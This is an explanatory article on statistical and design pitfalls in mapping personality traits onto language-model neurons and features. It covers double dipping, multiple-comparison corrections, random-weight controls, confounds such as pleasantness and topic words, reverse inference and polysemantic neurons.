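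At a threshold of p < 0.001, about eight of the 8,064 voxels should appear active by chance. Finding sixteen is unremarkable, because standard preprocessing averages each voxel with its neighbours, which makes false positives occur in clusters. When the researchers applied two standard corrections for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at very lenient thresholds.

Clusters on an activation map look more convincing than scattered dots, and many researchers relied on a minimum cluster size to guard against false positives. In the full article on the salmon, Bennett and colleagues cite simulations in which a threshold of p < 0.005 with a minimum of ten voxels produced "active" clusters in random noise almost every time. They also found that 9 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session had corrected for multiple comparisons.

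The study compared photographs with rest, so even in a living fish, those 16 voxels would have been evidence of a response to pictures. A caption about emotions or social reasoning would have gone well beyond that evidence.

### Plotting neurons on the sentences that picked them

Suppose the researcher with 60 items keeps the best 1,000 neurons and draws a heatmap of their activations on the same 60 items. The extraversion items will be visibly brighter even if the pattern is due only to chance. In that case, the selected neurons would have an average AUC just under 0.8 on these items but about 0.5 on new ones.

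Statisticians call it double dipping, or circular analysis, when a researcher uses the same data both to choose what to look at and to measure it. The review *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) quotes a 1949 warning about the practice and finds that it is still common.

The most relevant precedent comes from research on human personality. *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) pointed out that brain-imaging studies had reported correlations that looked too high to be possible. In one study, proneness to anxiety correlated at 0.96 with activity in a single brain region. Noise in the two measures limits how strongly they can correlate. If a personality scale has a reliability of 0.8 and a brain measure 0.7, even a perfect underlying relationship should give a correlation of only about √(0.8 × 0.7),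 or 0.75.

Vul and colleagues asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had obtained their figures, and 53 replied. In 28 cases, the researchers had correlated every voxel with the personality score, kept the voxels with high correlations, and used the same data to report the correlation in those voxels. Vul and colleagues simulated this procedure with pure noise for 10 people and 10,000 voxels, and it produced very high correlations and a tidy scatterplot. They also searched ten trading days of data on 3,315 stocks and found a set whose daily changes correlated at −0.87 with the temperature at a weather station in Alaska.

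Circular selection and multiple comparisons are separate problems, and fixing one can leave the other in place. A strict threshold may correctly establish that a neuron is related to extraversion, but the plotted difference will still be too large. Neurons pass the threshold partly because of real signal and partly because noise inflated the difference, and that inflation does not recur on new sentences.

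An analysis can also be circular when it appears to separate training data from test data. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) analysed brain scans of people who looked at pictures while doing one of two tasks. They first selected voxels using all the data, then trained a classifier on half the scanning runs and tested it on the other half. It identified both the task and the kind of object in the picture with over 90% accuracy. Random numbers put through the same steps gave equivalent results. When they selected voxels without the test data, accuracy for the task fell to chance, so the original result was entirely an artefact. Accuracy for the object fell to about 75% but stayed significant, so the original result had exaggerated a real effect.

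The same thing happens if a researcher picks 40 neurons using all 60 questionnaire items and then cross-validates a probe on those 40. The researcher never trains the probe on the item it classifies, but has already used that item to choose the neurons.

### Held-out sentences, shuffled labels and corrected thresholds

The simplest remedy is to choose the neurons using one set of sentences and draw the map from another. If the selection captured only noise, the brightness will disappear. The two sets should also use different sentence templates, because a held-out sentence that reuses a template from the first set will share its incidental features.

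The BFI-2's 60 items are too few to split comfortably. Each half has 6 items for a trait and 24 for comparison, which raises the standard deviation of a chance AUC to 0.13. A single neuron chosen on the first half would need an AUC of about 0.72 on the second to pass a one-sided 5% test. Writing more sentences is usually better than splitting the existing items.

Shuffling the labels uses all the data at once. The researcher keeps the recorded activations, assigns the label "extraversion" to 12 of the 60 items at random, and repeats the whole search, including the selection step. The best score from that search is one example of what luck can do in this model with these items. After *B* shuffles, the p-value for the real best score is

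$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles whose best score is at least the real one}}{B+1}$$

With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, and with 100 it is just under 0.01. Each shuffle reuses the same activations, so the correlations between neurons stay intact, and there is no need to estimate them or run the model again.

The shuffles have to match how the sentences were built. If each extraverted sentence is paired with an introverted one about the same situation, the researcher should swap labels only within pairs. If 20 sentences share one template, their labels should move together. Treating them as 20 independent observations makes chance look like a less likely explanation than it is.

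A third option is to keep the p-values and set a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. For 458,752 neurons, the threshold is about 0.0000001. With 60 items, a neuron would need an AUC of roughly 0.94 to pass, so a neuron with a true AUC of 0.8 would almost certainly fail.

False-discovery correction is more forgiving. It tolerates some false alarms but limits their expected share of the neurons that pass. In the standard version, by Benjamini and Hochberg, the researcher sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which

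$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

The first *k* neurons count as discoveries. If *k* is 1,000, for example, the threshold is about 0.00011. About 50 of the 458,752 neurons would have p-values below that by chance, which is 5% of the 1,000 discoveries. This error rate suits a map better than a claim about one neuron, because a few wrong cells among a thousand do little harm to a map.

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) applied both shuffling and held-out selection to a language model. It tested whether any place inside Mistral-7B arranges demographic groups the way their answers to American opinion surveys do, so that groups with similar opinions have similar activations. It scored 1,089 places, including 1,024 attention heads, by the correlation between the two arrangements. Shuffling the group labels showed that the best head would need a correlation above a threshold of 0.34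 to 0.46, depending on the kind of group, to be significant at the 5% level.

The best heads in the real data all scored above that line, but their scores fell on data that had not been used to select them. For groups defined by age and political party, the best score fell from 0.74 to about 0.6. For groups defined by race and religion, it fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32, and the best head tended to differ between halves of the data. So for race and religion, the evidence supports a weak effect somewhere in the model but gives little reason to attribute it to a particular head.

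The better remedy depends on how well the researcher documented the search. *CogEEGAgent* (2026) compares shuffling with testing on held-out data in a simulation based on electrical recordings from the scalp. There were only 9 or 12 combinations of region and time window to choose from, yet reporting the best one without correction raised the false-alarm rate from the intended 5% to 16.5%. Testing the chosen combination on held-out data lowered the rate to 4.9%. Shuffling detected real effects more often than the held-out test did, but it corrects only for a search that the researcher can repeat in full. A researcher who tried several layers, token positions and scores before settling on one map would have to repeat all of those attempts in every shuffle. If some attempts were not recorded, testing the chosen map on new sentences still protects against their effect.

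### A network that has learned nothing

All of these methods test whether a pattern would recur with new sentences. But a pattern can recur even if it doesn't depend on what the model learned in training. To check for this, a researcher can run the same analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, with random weights. The paper feeds it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averages the activations over the tokens of each sentence. It then reduces each layer to its principal components and correlates each component with whether the review is positive or negative. The resulting map has a cell for each component of each layer, coloured if the correlation has p < 0.05. Some cells are coloured, as if parts of this network tracked sentiment. A simple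 probe trained on the layers also predicts the sentiment of unseen sentences better than chance.

The two results look alike, but chance could explain only the correlations. Each correlation is weak, and the paper deliberately omits a correction for multiple comparisons, which the correlations would not be expected to survive. The probe was tested on held-out sentences, so luck in the training sentences cannot explain its accuracy. A random network still consistently turns "awful" into one vector and "wonderful" into another. The average over a sentence therefore preserves some information about its words, and a probe can learn that some words go with bad reviews. The information about sentiment is real, but it comes from the text and the probe's training labels, and the network only passes it along.

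An appendix to the paper measures how much difference this makes by comparing probes trained on pretrained models with probes on 100 randomised copies. The p-value formula is the same as for shuffled labels.

| What the probe predicts | Model | Compared with simple guessing | Compared with 100 random networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | Much better in every layer | No layer clearly better |
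| Each word's part of speech | BERT | Better | Only the middle layers clearly better, and by much less |
| Latitude and longitude of a named place | Pythia-160m | About 100 standard deviations better, even before the first layer | About 25 standard deviations better by the final layers |

In the third experiment, the random copies kept the trained word vectors and had random weights only in the layers above them. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers lowered this to about 38%, while with trained layers it stayed somewhat higher. So training the layers contributed something, but if the trained model had been compared only with guessing, information already in the word vectors would have looked like a result of that training.

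The probe's accuracy on sentiment looked impressive compared with guessing, but it was no evidence of what BERT had learned. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. The experiment used 1,000 sentences and averaged away word order, and the later layers were already starting to outperform the random copies.

The paper's distinction also applies to personality maps. Suppose a researcher gives the BFI-2 items to a copy of Llama-3-8B with random weights. Some neurons will separate the extraversion items by luck, and a correction or a fresh set of items will remove them. Others may separate them because words such as "talkative" and "outgoing" are common in extraversion items and rare in the rest. Those neurons could pass the correction and also separate new items with similar words. If the trained model's map is no better than the random one, it shows no effect of training. A better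 map would show that training added something, but that might be knowledge of the trait or knowledge of grammar, topic or tone.

What a comparison with a random network tests depends on which weights are randomised. Randomising all of them tests the effect of training as a whole. Randomising everything except the word vectors, as in the experiment with places, tests what the layers add to those vectors. Randomising a single layer tests that layer's contribution. For maps of the residual stream, another control that takes little compute is to rotate the activations at random, which mixes every coordinate with all the others but preserves the information in the full pattern. If the rotated activations yield equally good "extraversion coordinates", the original coordinates were not special.

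### Readable features in random transformers

Some personality studies look for sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons, partly because features are easier to describe. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether features that are easy to describe are a sign that the model has learned something.

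They trained SAEs on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A large language model then described what each feature responds to, based on example texts. Next, it was given texts with some words marked and judged from the description whether the feature responds to those words. Better descriptions make these judgements more accurate, so their accuracy serves as a score for how interpretable the feature is.

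In many settings, features from random models scored about as well as those from trained models. The gap was wider in the smallest models and narrow in the largest. Heap and colleagues also tested a control that kept the trained weights but replaced each word's vector with new random numbers every time the word occurred, and its score fell nearly to chance. Apparently the features needed each word to have the same vector every time, which random weights do not prevent.

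Features from random models, however, usually responded to one word or a handful, at every depth, while features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect of something more abstract. Heap and colleagues accordingly claim only that a high average interpretability score is not evidence that SAEs have found something in a trained model. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing. A description that fits the top examples of a feature labelled "extraversion" is therefore weak support for the label. The label would be better supported if the feature responded to many differently worded sentences and had no counterpart in a random model.

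An SAE can also be partly random and still score about as well as an ordinary one. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used trained language models, including Llama-3-8B, but restricted what the SAEs could learn. In some versions, they fixed each feature's direction at random or let it move only slightly from a random start. In another, they randomly set and fixed the weights that determine which texts activate each feature. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. On a test of whether editing features changes the model's output as intended, the restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

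They also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, so they could check which ones the SAEs recovered. When some features were common and others rare, as in real text, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, while accounting for 71% of the variation in the data. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

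## Is the neuron responding to the trait or to something that goes with it?

Collecting more sentences makes a chance pattern less likely, but it doesn't remove other differences between the two sets. If every extraverted sentence is cheerful and every introverted one is gloomy, ten thousand pairs will only measure a neuron's response to cheerfulness more precisely.

In a large sample, differences are almost everywhere. With 1,000 high-trait and 1,000 low-trait prompts, Zheng and colleagues counted the neurons in one layer whose Cohen's *d* exceeded various thresholds in either direction. For openness, the counts were:

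| Cohen's *d* beyond | Llama-3-8B, layer 12 (14,336 neurons) | Qwen2.5-7B, layer 14 (18,944 neurons) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 8,584 (59.9%) | 12,694 (67.0%) |
| 0.8 | 5,799 (40.5%) | 9,491 (50.1%) |
| 1.0 | 4,363 (30.4%) | 7,284 (38.5%) |

If activations are normally distributed, a *d* of 0.5 means that a random prompt from one set gives a higher activation than a random prompt from the other about 64% of the time, and a *d* of 1.0 means 76%. A map that coloured every neuron beyond 0.5 would colour six cells in ten in the Llama layer, so a caption that located openness in the coloured cells would be attributing it to most of the layer.

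All the neurons in a layer read the same residual-stream vector *x*. If one set of prompts shifts that vector by *v*, the input to neuron *i*'s gate shifts by *v · g_i*, where *g_i* is the neuron's gate weights. This is zero only if those weights are exactly perpendicular to the shift. Anything that consistently changes the vector, whether a trait or an exclamation mark, will therefore move thousands of neurons at least slightly.

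Zheng and colleagues gave both sets of prompts the same questions, the same instruction to play a character and the same final token, where they recorded the activations. The personality descriptions differed. In condensed form, those for high openness mention creativity, curiosity and art, while those for low openness mention practicality, routine and tradition. The paper selects neurons with a large *d* and a large difference in means, and says this excludes neurons involved in general language processing. But a neuron that responds to any mention of art could easily meet both requirements.

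### Eight confounds and how to control them

A confound is any difference between the compared sentences, other than the trait, that could explain the neuron's response. The table lists eight common confounds for extraversion, each with a comparison that has the problem and one that avoids it.

| Confound | Confounded comparison | Matched comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Topic words | "I love meeting new people" / "I love reading novels" | "I hope the party ends late" / "I hope the party ends early" |
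| Pleasantness | "My friends cheer me up" / "I sit at home and mope" | "Company cheers me up" / "Solitude cheers me up" |
| Intensity | "I absolutely adore crowds" / "I don't mind being alone" | "I absolutely adore crowds" / "I absolutely adore solitude" |
| Punctuation | "Let's invite everyone!" / "Let's stay in." | "Let's invite everyone." / "Let's stay in." |
| Length | "I like big parties where I can talk to lots of people" / "I like solitude" | "I like big groups" / "I like small groups" |
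| First person | "I chat on the train" / "He reads on the train" | "She chats on the train" / "She reads on the train", then both again with "I" |
| Presence of a persona prompt | "You are an extravert" / no instruction | "You are an extravert" / "You are an introvert", with "You are left-handed" as a further control |
| The word the model is about to produce | "Is the speaker an extravert or an introvert?" after every sentence | "Answer A for extravert and B for introvert" in half the prompts, with the letters swapped in the other half |

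No single pair of sentences controls for everything. The sentences about the party share a topic but differ in "late" and "early", so a neuron that responds to words about time could separate them. Negation is another common problem, because introverted sentences often say what a person doesn't do. A researcher can add pairs in which the extravert's sentence contains the negative word, such as "I never want the party to end" and "I always want the party to end". A neuron that separates the two ends of the trait in many differently built pairs is a much better candidate for a trait neuron than one that does so in only one kind of pair.

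Topic words are especially hard to avoid. Even in the multiple-choice personality test for language models presented in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024), the most frequent words in the high-trait options differ from those in the low-trait options. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that shared wording can distort how similar two texts appear in a model's internal representations. Two extraverted sentences about parties may therefore have similar representations mainly because both are about parties.

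Research on emotion has the same problem. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) compares tests that rely on emotion words to a depression screening that only detects patients who say "I am depressed". It argues that a claim about emotion inside a model should still hold when emotion words are removed. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) provides 480 texts for such tests, including texts that convey moderate or peak emotion without naming it and vivid stories with no emotional content. On an earlier, smaller set of this kind, probes in six models perfectly separated emotional from unemotional texts, even in early layers.

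That result is a reason not to dismiss every trait map as a map of keywords. Models can evidently detect emotion from a described situation, and they may be able to detect traits the same way. But a probe reads many activations at once, so its success doesn't show that any single neuron would respond without the keywords. The vivid, unemotional stories check whether the probe is only detecting vivid writing.

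Researchers can also test whether the words alone activate the neuron. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tested the 100 best candidates for "reasoning features" in each of several models and layers by inserting the words that activated each feature most strongly into text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, 45% to 90% of the features became significantly more active. A similar test for extraversion would add "lively" and "energy" to a washing-machine manual and check whether the neuron became more active.

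Grammatical person can matter too. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) uses third-person descriptions of emotions because earlier work had found that first-person writing and role-play can each shift the direction that represents an emotion. Ma and colleagues use a neutral prompt alongside their high-trait and low-trait persona prompts. If a neuron is more active under both the extraverted and the introverted prompt than under the neutral one, it may be responding to the model being assigned any pronounced personality.

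### Pleasantness and the Big Five

Pleasantness is a particular problem because one end of most Big Five traits sounds better than the other. Most people would rather be called hardworking than lazy, or cooperative than uncooperative. A neuron that responds to praise could therefore look like a conscientiousness neuron in one study and an agreeableness neuron in another.

*Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits* (2025) gives some idea of how strong this influence is. The study grouped 2,818 personality adjectives by the similarity of the vectors a language model assigns to them. The tightest group contained words for inadequacy, such as "unlovable", "incompetent" and "unlikable". In Big Five terms, "incompetent" is closest to low conscientiousness and "unlikable" to low agreeableness, so these words are alike in being insults rather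 than in describing the same trait.

If pleasantness explained most trait maps, the directions that researchers find for different traits should overlap. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found overlap, for example between agreeableness and openness. But *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that the five trait directions are nearly perpendicular, which is evidence against one shared quality behind all of them. This result is much weaker evidence against the directions tracking topic words. Sentences about extraversion tend to mention parties and sentences about conscientiousness tend to mention deadlines, so directions that tracked only the topic could also be nearly perpendicular.

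Some overlap may also be a real feature of how models represent meaning. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) studied 32 scales of meaning and found that many of their directions overlap. Pushing a model along one scale's direction also tended to change its output on other scales with similar directions.

### Separating sociability from pleasantness

A researcher can separate two qualities with a 2×2 design, writing sentences for all four combinations of them. The activations below are invented averages for one neuron over many sentences of each kind.

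| | Pleasant | Unpleasant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sociable | 2.0 ("I had a lovely time chatting with the neighbours") | 0.6 ("I pestered the neighbours until they walked off") |
| Solitary | 1.9 ("I had a lovely time reading by myself") | 0.5 ("I sulked by myself until the guests left") |

Many studies in effect compare only the top left cell with the bottom right. That difference is 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the neuron looks like a strong extraversion neuron. The full table allows the researcher to compare sociable with solitary sentences at each level of pleasantness and take the average:

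$$\text{trait effect} = \frac{(2.0-1.9)+(0.6-0.5)}{2} = 0.1$$

The effect of pleasantness comes from the same four numbers:

$$\text{pleasantness effect} = \frac{(2.0-0.6)+(1.9-0.5)}{2} = 1.4$$

The usual contrast is the sum of these two effects, whatever the four numbers are. Here, pleasantness accounts for 1.4 of the 1.5, or 93%. A researcher who compared unpleasant sociable sentences with pleasant solitary ones would get 0.6 − 1.9 = −1.3 and might call the same neuron an introversion neuron.

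Real sets of sentences are rarely as lopsided as that, but a small imbalance is enough to mislead. For this neuron, the difference between sociable and solitary sentences is

$$0.1 + 1.4 \times (p_{\text{sociable}} - p_{\text{solitary}})$$

where each *p* is the share of pleasant sentences in that set. If 80% of the sociable sentences and 30% of the solitary ones are pleasant, the difference is 0.8. Even if the shares are 55% and 45%, pleasantness contributes 0.14, which is more than the trait does.

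A larger sample can make the trait effect statistically significant without making it important. Suppose the activations within each cell have a standard deviation of 1. With 200 sentences per cell, the trait effect has a standard error of about 0.07, so an effect of 0.1 could well be due to chance. With 5,000 per cell, the standard error is 0.014 and the effect is clearly real, but it is still one-fourteenth the size of the pleasantness effect.

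Reporting all four averages is best, because the two effects can be misleading by themselves. If a neuron averages 2.0 for pleasant sociable sentences and 0.5 for the other three kinds, both effects are 0.75, even though the neuron responds only when sociability and pleasantness occur together.

Psychologists used similar designs to study human personality decades ago. *Personality Dimensions Through Trait Inferences* (1984) builds on a 1967 study that chose adjectives so that a word's favourability could vary separately from what it describes. For example, "bold" and "rash" both describe someone who takes risks, but only "bold" is a compliment. "Cautious" and "timid" differ in the same way. The 1967 study had to leave out adjectives that couldn't be paired like this, including words about achievement and affiliation, and the 1984 study brought those back.

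Those omitted words are close to conscientiousness and agreeableness, so a clean 2×2 design is probably harder for these traits than for extraversion. It is harder still for neuroticism, because unpleasant emotion is part of the trait's definition. A researcher can at least vary the event separately from the reaction to it. "I won the prize and lay awake worrying about the speech" describes a good event and a neurotic reaction, while "I lost my job and slept soundly" describes a bad event and a calm reaction. A neuron that responds to bad news will activate more strongly on the sentence about the job. But the worry in the first sentence is also unpleasant, and a researcher can't remove it without removing the neuroticism.

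### What a paraphrase test can rule out

Another way to check for confounds is to reword the sentences and see whether the response persists. *From Representations to Behaviors* did this for one SAE feature per trait, each chosen partly because boosting or suppressing it changed the model's answers. Each trait had 500 pairs of sentences. Both sentences in a pair start with the same situation, then one describes a high-trait reaction and the other a low-trait one. A language model rewrote every pair with different vocabulary and syntax but the same meaning. The table shows how many of the 500 high-trait and 500 low-trait sentences activated the feature.

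| Trait | Original: high / low | Gap | Reworded: high / low | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeableness | 202 / 45 | 157 | 224 / 64 | 160 |
| Conscientiousness | 347 / 31 | 316 | 349 / 20 | 329 |
| Extraversion | 429 / 110 | 319 | 446 / 148 | 298 |
| Neuroticism | 322 / 48 | 274 | 252 / 101 | 151 |
| Openness | 234 / 102 | 132 | 208 / 113 | 95 |

All five features passed, because the test only required a gap of at least 80 sentences. Openness passed by just 15. The gaps for agreeableness, conscientiousness and extraversion barely changed, which is good evidence that these features don't depend on a few exact words. The gap for neuroticism shrank by 45%, so much of the original gap seems to have come from the wording.

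Passing the test doesn't show that a feature responds to the trait, because a good paraphrase preserves most of the other confounds. In the paper's worked example, someone needs reassurance after a break-up. The paraphrase changes the agreeable reaction from "warm, empathetic support" to "gentle, understanding encouragement", and from "kindness and hope" to "compassion and optimism". The new version is as pleasant and emotional as the old one and is still in the first person. In both versions, "so" introduces the agreeable reaction and "but" introduces the disagreeable one. A feature that responds to comforting language would pass, and so might one that responds to the absence of "but".

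A feature that responds only to particular words could still activate after paraphrasing if it responds to enough of them. The paper reports which tokens activate each feature most strongly in the original high-trait sentences. For agreeableness, they include "gently", "compassion" and "encouragement", which are almost the same words that the paraphrase introduces. In this example, the paraphrase mostly replaces some words that strongly activate the feature with others that also do.

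The token lists suggest other labels for some of the features. The extraversion feature responds most to words such as "energy", "enthusiasm", "lively" and "joy", and few of its top tokens are about other people. "Enthusiasm" would fit this list at least as well as "extraversion", though the list is consistent with both, since the version of the Big Five used in the paper counts activity and positive emotions as parts of extraversion. The two labels predict different responses to "I raced down the empty mountain, whooping with joy" and "I chatted quietly with a neighbour all afternoon".

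For openness, the top tokens include "unconventional" but also "conventional", "traditional" and "norms". The feature may respond to the topic of convention, whichever side the speaker takes. The lists cover only high-trait sentences, so they don't show whether this is the case. It would help to see which words activate the feature in the 102 low-openness sentences where it was active.

The conscientiousness feature peaks mainly at syntactic boundaries. In 346 of the 347 high-trait sentences that activated it, the full stop was among its three strongest tokens. But punctuation alone can't explain the activation. The low-trait sentences printed in the paper also end in full stops, yet the feature was active in only 31 of 500 low-trait sentences. Something earlier in the sentence must make the difference. It could be conscientiousness, but it could also be whether the behaviour sounds admirable,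 since the paper's example contrasts "I meticulously organize my tasks" with "I procrastinate". Adding pairs in which the conscientious person is less likeable, such as a colleague who reports every late arrival to the boss, would help to distinguish these explanations.

### "Persona neurons" that change with the topic

A neuron that responds to a trait should still respond when the topic changes. Wei and colleagues selected "persona neurons" separately for each of 30 topics and found that they differed from topic to topic. They take this as a sign that a model's personality depends on the situation, as it does in people.

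Wei and colleagues measure activations over all the tokens of the model's answers, so a neuron may be responding to the words in those answers rather than to the trait. A model playing a conscientious person will probably write about budgets when the topic is money and practice schedules when it is music, while a model playing a careless person will write about impulse purchases and missed rehearsals. A neuron that responds to words about budgeting would then count as a conscientiousness neuron for money but not for music. The study asks the same questions at both ends of the trait, but that cannot prevent this problem because the answers still differ.

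The study's figures suggest that subtracting activity on low-trait prompts from activity on high-trait prompts does not always remove information about the topic. For each new question, Wei and colleagues compared this difference in activity with stored patterns for the 30 topics, then checked whether the two closest patterns included the topic that a separate text classifier assigned to the question. With 30 equally common topics, guessing would succeed about 7% of the time. The success rate was 27.2% for openness on one set of questions and above 12% in eight of the other nine tests. For agreeableness on the other set, it was 6.1%, no better than guessing.

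Wei and colleagues plotted answers from four topics within one trait, and each topic forms its own cluster. This evidence is also weaker than it looks, because they drew the plot with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the topic labels to find the combinations of activations that best separate the groups. The analysis is therefore circular, and the method itself produces some of the separation.

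A direct test would be to select neurons using 29 of the topics, measure them on the thirtieth, and repeat until every topic has been left out once. A neuron that responds to budgeting would usually fail on music, so topic words would be hard-pressed to explain a neuron that separates high from low conscientiousness on almost every unseen topic. That neuron could still be responding to pleasantness, because a conscientious character is likely to sound more capable and likeable than a careless one on any topic. To check for this, the test would need unlikeable conscientious characters and likeable careless ones in every topic.

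## What else makes the same neuron fire?

A neuron could separate sociable from solitary sentences on every topic, whether pleasant or unpleasant, and still not be an extraversion neuron. It might also respond to football scores, recipes and French verbs. A map made only from trait sentences and their matched counterparts can't show this, because it includes no other text.

### Reverse inference

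*Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) describes the same problem in brain imaging. Experiments show that a brain region becomes active during a certain kind of thinking. Researchers then see the region active during a different task and conclude that people were thinking that way again. Poldrack calls this reverse inference, and it isn't logically valid because other kinds of thinking may activate the same region. For example, early studies found that the anterior cingulate cortex responds to conflict in a task, and many papers then treated its activity as a sign of conflict. *When fixing problems kills personal development* recounts later work showing that effort activates the region even without conflict.

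An activation map invites the same inference. It shows that extraverted sentences make a neuron fire, meaning that its activation passes some threshold. But the label "extraversion neuron" suggests that when the neuron fires, the text is extraverted. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of that, where *E* means that a sentence is extraverted and *F* that the neuron fires:

$$P(E \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid E)\,P(E)}{P(F \mid E)\,P(E) + P(F \mid \text{not } E)\,P(\text{not } E)}$$

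Suppose a neuron fires on 90% of extraverted sentences and 5% of others, and 1 sentence in 1,000 is extraverted. Then

$$P(E \mid F) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 0.018$$

Of 100,000 sentences, 100 are extraverted. The neuron fires on 90 of those and on 4,995 of the other 99,900, so only about 1.8% of the sentences it fires on are extraverted.

Extraverted sentences would make up at least half of the neuron's firings only if it fired on fewer than 1 in 1,000 other sentences. A typical comparison set is too small to establish that. If the neuron fires on none of the 200 comparison sentences, its true rate on such sentences could still be as high as 1.5%, and then only about 6% of its firings in ordinary text would be on extraverted sentences.

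Poldrack made a similar calculation for a region in Broca's area, which researchers associate with language. In a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons, the region was active in 19% of those that involved language and 8% of those that did not. If a task has a 50% chance of involving language, seeing the region active raises that chance to 69%. This observation multiplies the odds by 2.3, which is weak evidence by the usual convention. Seeing the imaginary neuron fire multiplies the odds of extraversion by 18, which counts as strong evidence. Extraversion remains unlikely only because it was so unlikely beforehand.

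The inference therefore works much better where the trait is common. If half the prompts in an experiment ask for an extravert and half for an introvert, and the neuron fires at the same two rates, 95% of its firings will be on extraverted text. A researcher who sees only that experiment has good reason to take the neuron's firing as a sign of extraversion there, but not in a news article or a computer program.

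### An illusion in BERT

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) how much a unit's apparent meaning can depend on the texts a researcher uses. They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT. The sentences came from Quora questions, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the 768 numbers in BERT's final layer at the marker that starts every text. They call these numbers neurons, but the numbers are coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons.

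The researchers then read the sentences with the highest values on a given coordinate. For coordinate 221, the top Quora questions are about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". The top sentences in the question-answering passages begin with a date and report an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the top sentences from the novels, a character takes out an object, such as a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher with only one of these collections would have found a clear label for the coordinate, but that label would not have fit the other two collections.

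To find out how common this is, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the sentences with the highest values on one coordinate. Others contained the sentences with the highest values along a random direction, which is a combination of all 768 coordinates with random weights. The rest contained random sentences. Two annotators judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were random.

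| How the ten sentences were chosen | Number annotated | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest values on one coordinate | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) |
| Highest values in a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) |
| At random | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) |

Each coordinate had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four collections, though this average may come from only a few coordinates. The counts for the separate collections add up to 25, so the paper's "25 neurons" were probably 25 sets of sentences, some of them for the same coordinate.

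Random directions looked as meaningful as single coordinates, so a clear pattern in the top sentences is no evidence that a coordinate has a special role. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three reasons why the patterns appear and then change:

- The collections are unusual in different ways. A simple classifier could tell with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from, so the top sentences from each collection lie in different regions of BERT's space.
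- BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. The ten sentences furthest out in some direction are often neighbours, so they resemble each other even if the direction has no consistent meaning.
- People see patterns that aren't there. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per set on average and another found 1.6.

The paper also found some meanings that carried over from one collection to another. Within a single collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a coordinate's value for 23–30% of word-coordinate pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. This held in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, still far more than chance would produce across all four. So BERT has some directions with a stable meaning, but reading the top ten sentences is a poor way to find them.

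Sets of trait sentences are probably even narrower than a collection of Quora questions, so personality maps could produce the same illusion. But the result doesn't automatically apply to MLP neurons. Each MLP neuron has its own non-linear function, so there is a stronger case for treating it as a natural unit than for treating a coordinate as one.

### Neurons with several meanings

A polysemantic neuron responds to two or more unrelated things. It might respond to both sociable sentences and recipes, perhaps because a model has more concepts to represent than neurons. These multiple meanings are real, whereas an apparent meaning in the BERT experiment could result from which texts happened to be in the collection.

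Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, re-examined a neuron in GPT-2 XL that earlier work had labelled "possibly monosemantic", or having a single meaning. They grouped texts that activated it strongly and had a language model describe each group. The descriptions included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and the words "a" and "an" before nouns. A personality study that mapped this neuron's activation on first-person trait sentences might have shown only its response to personal experiences.

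Counts of meanings per neuron are rough. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach in *NeuronScope* and found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in the four layers of Llama-3.1-8B they studied, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. They chose the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which may have more meanings than most neurons do. Some of the meanings also overlap. One neuron's six final descriptions include both the symbol that starts a comment in Python code and the first character of a line that starts a comment.

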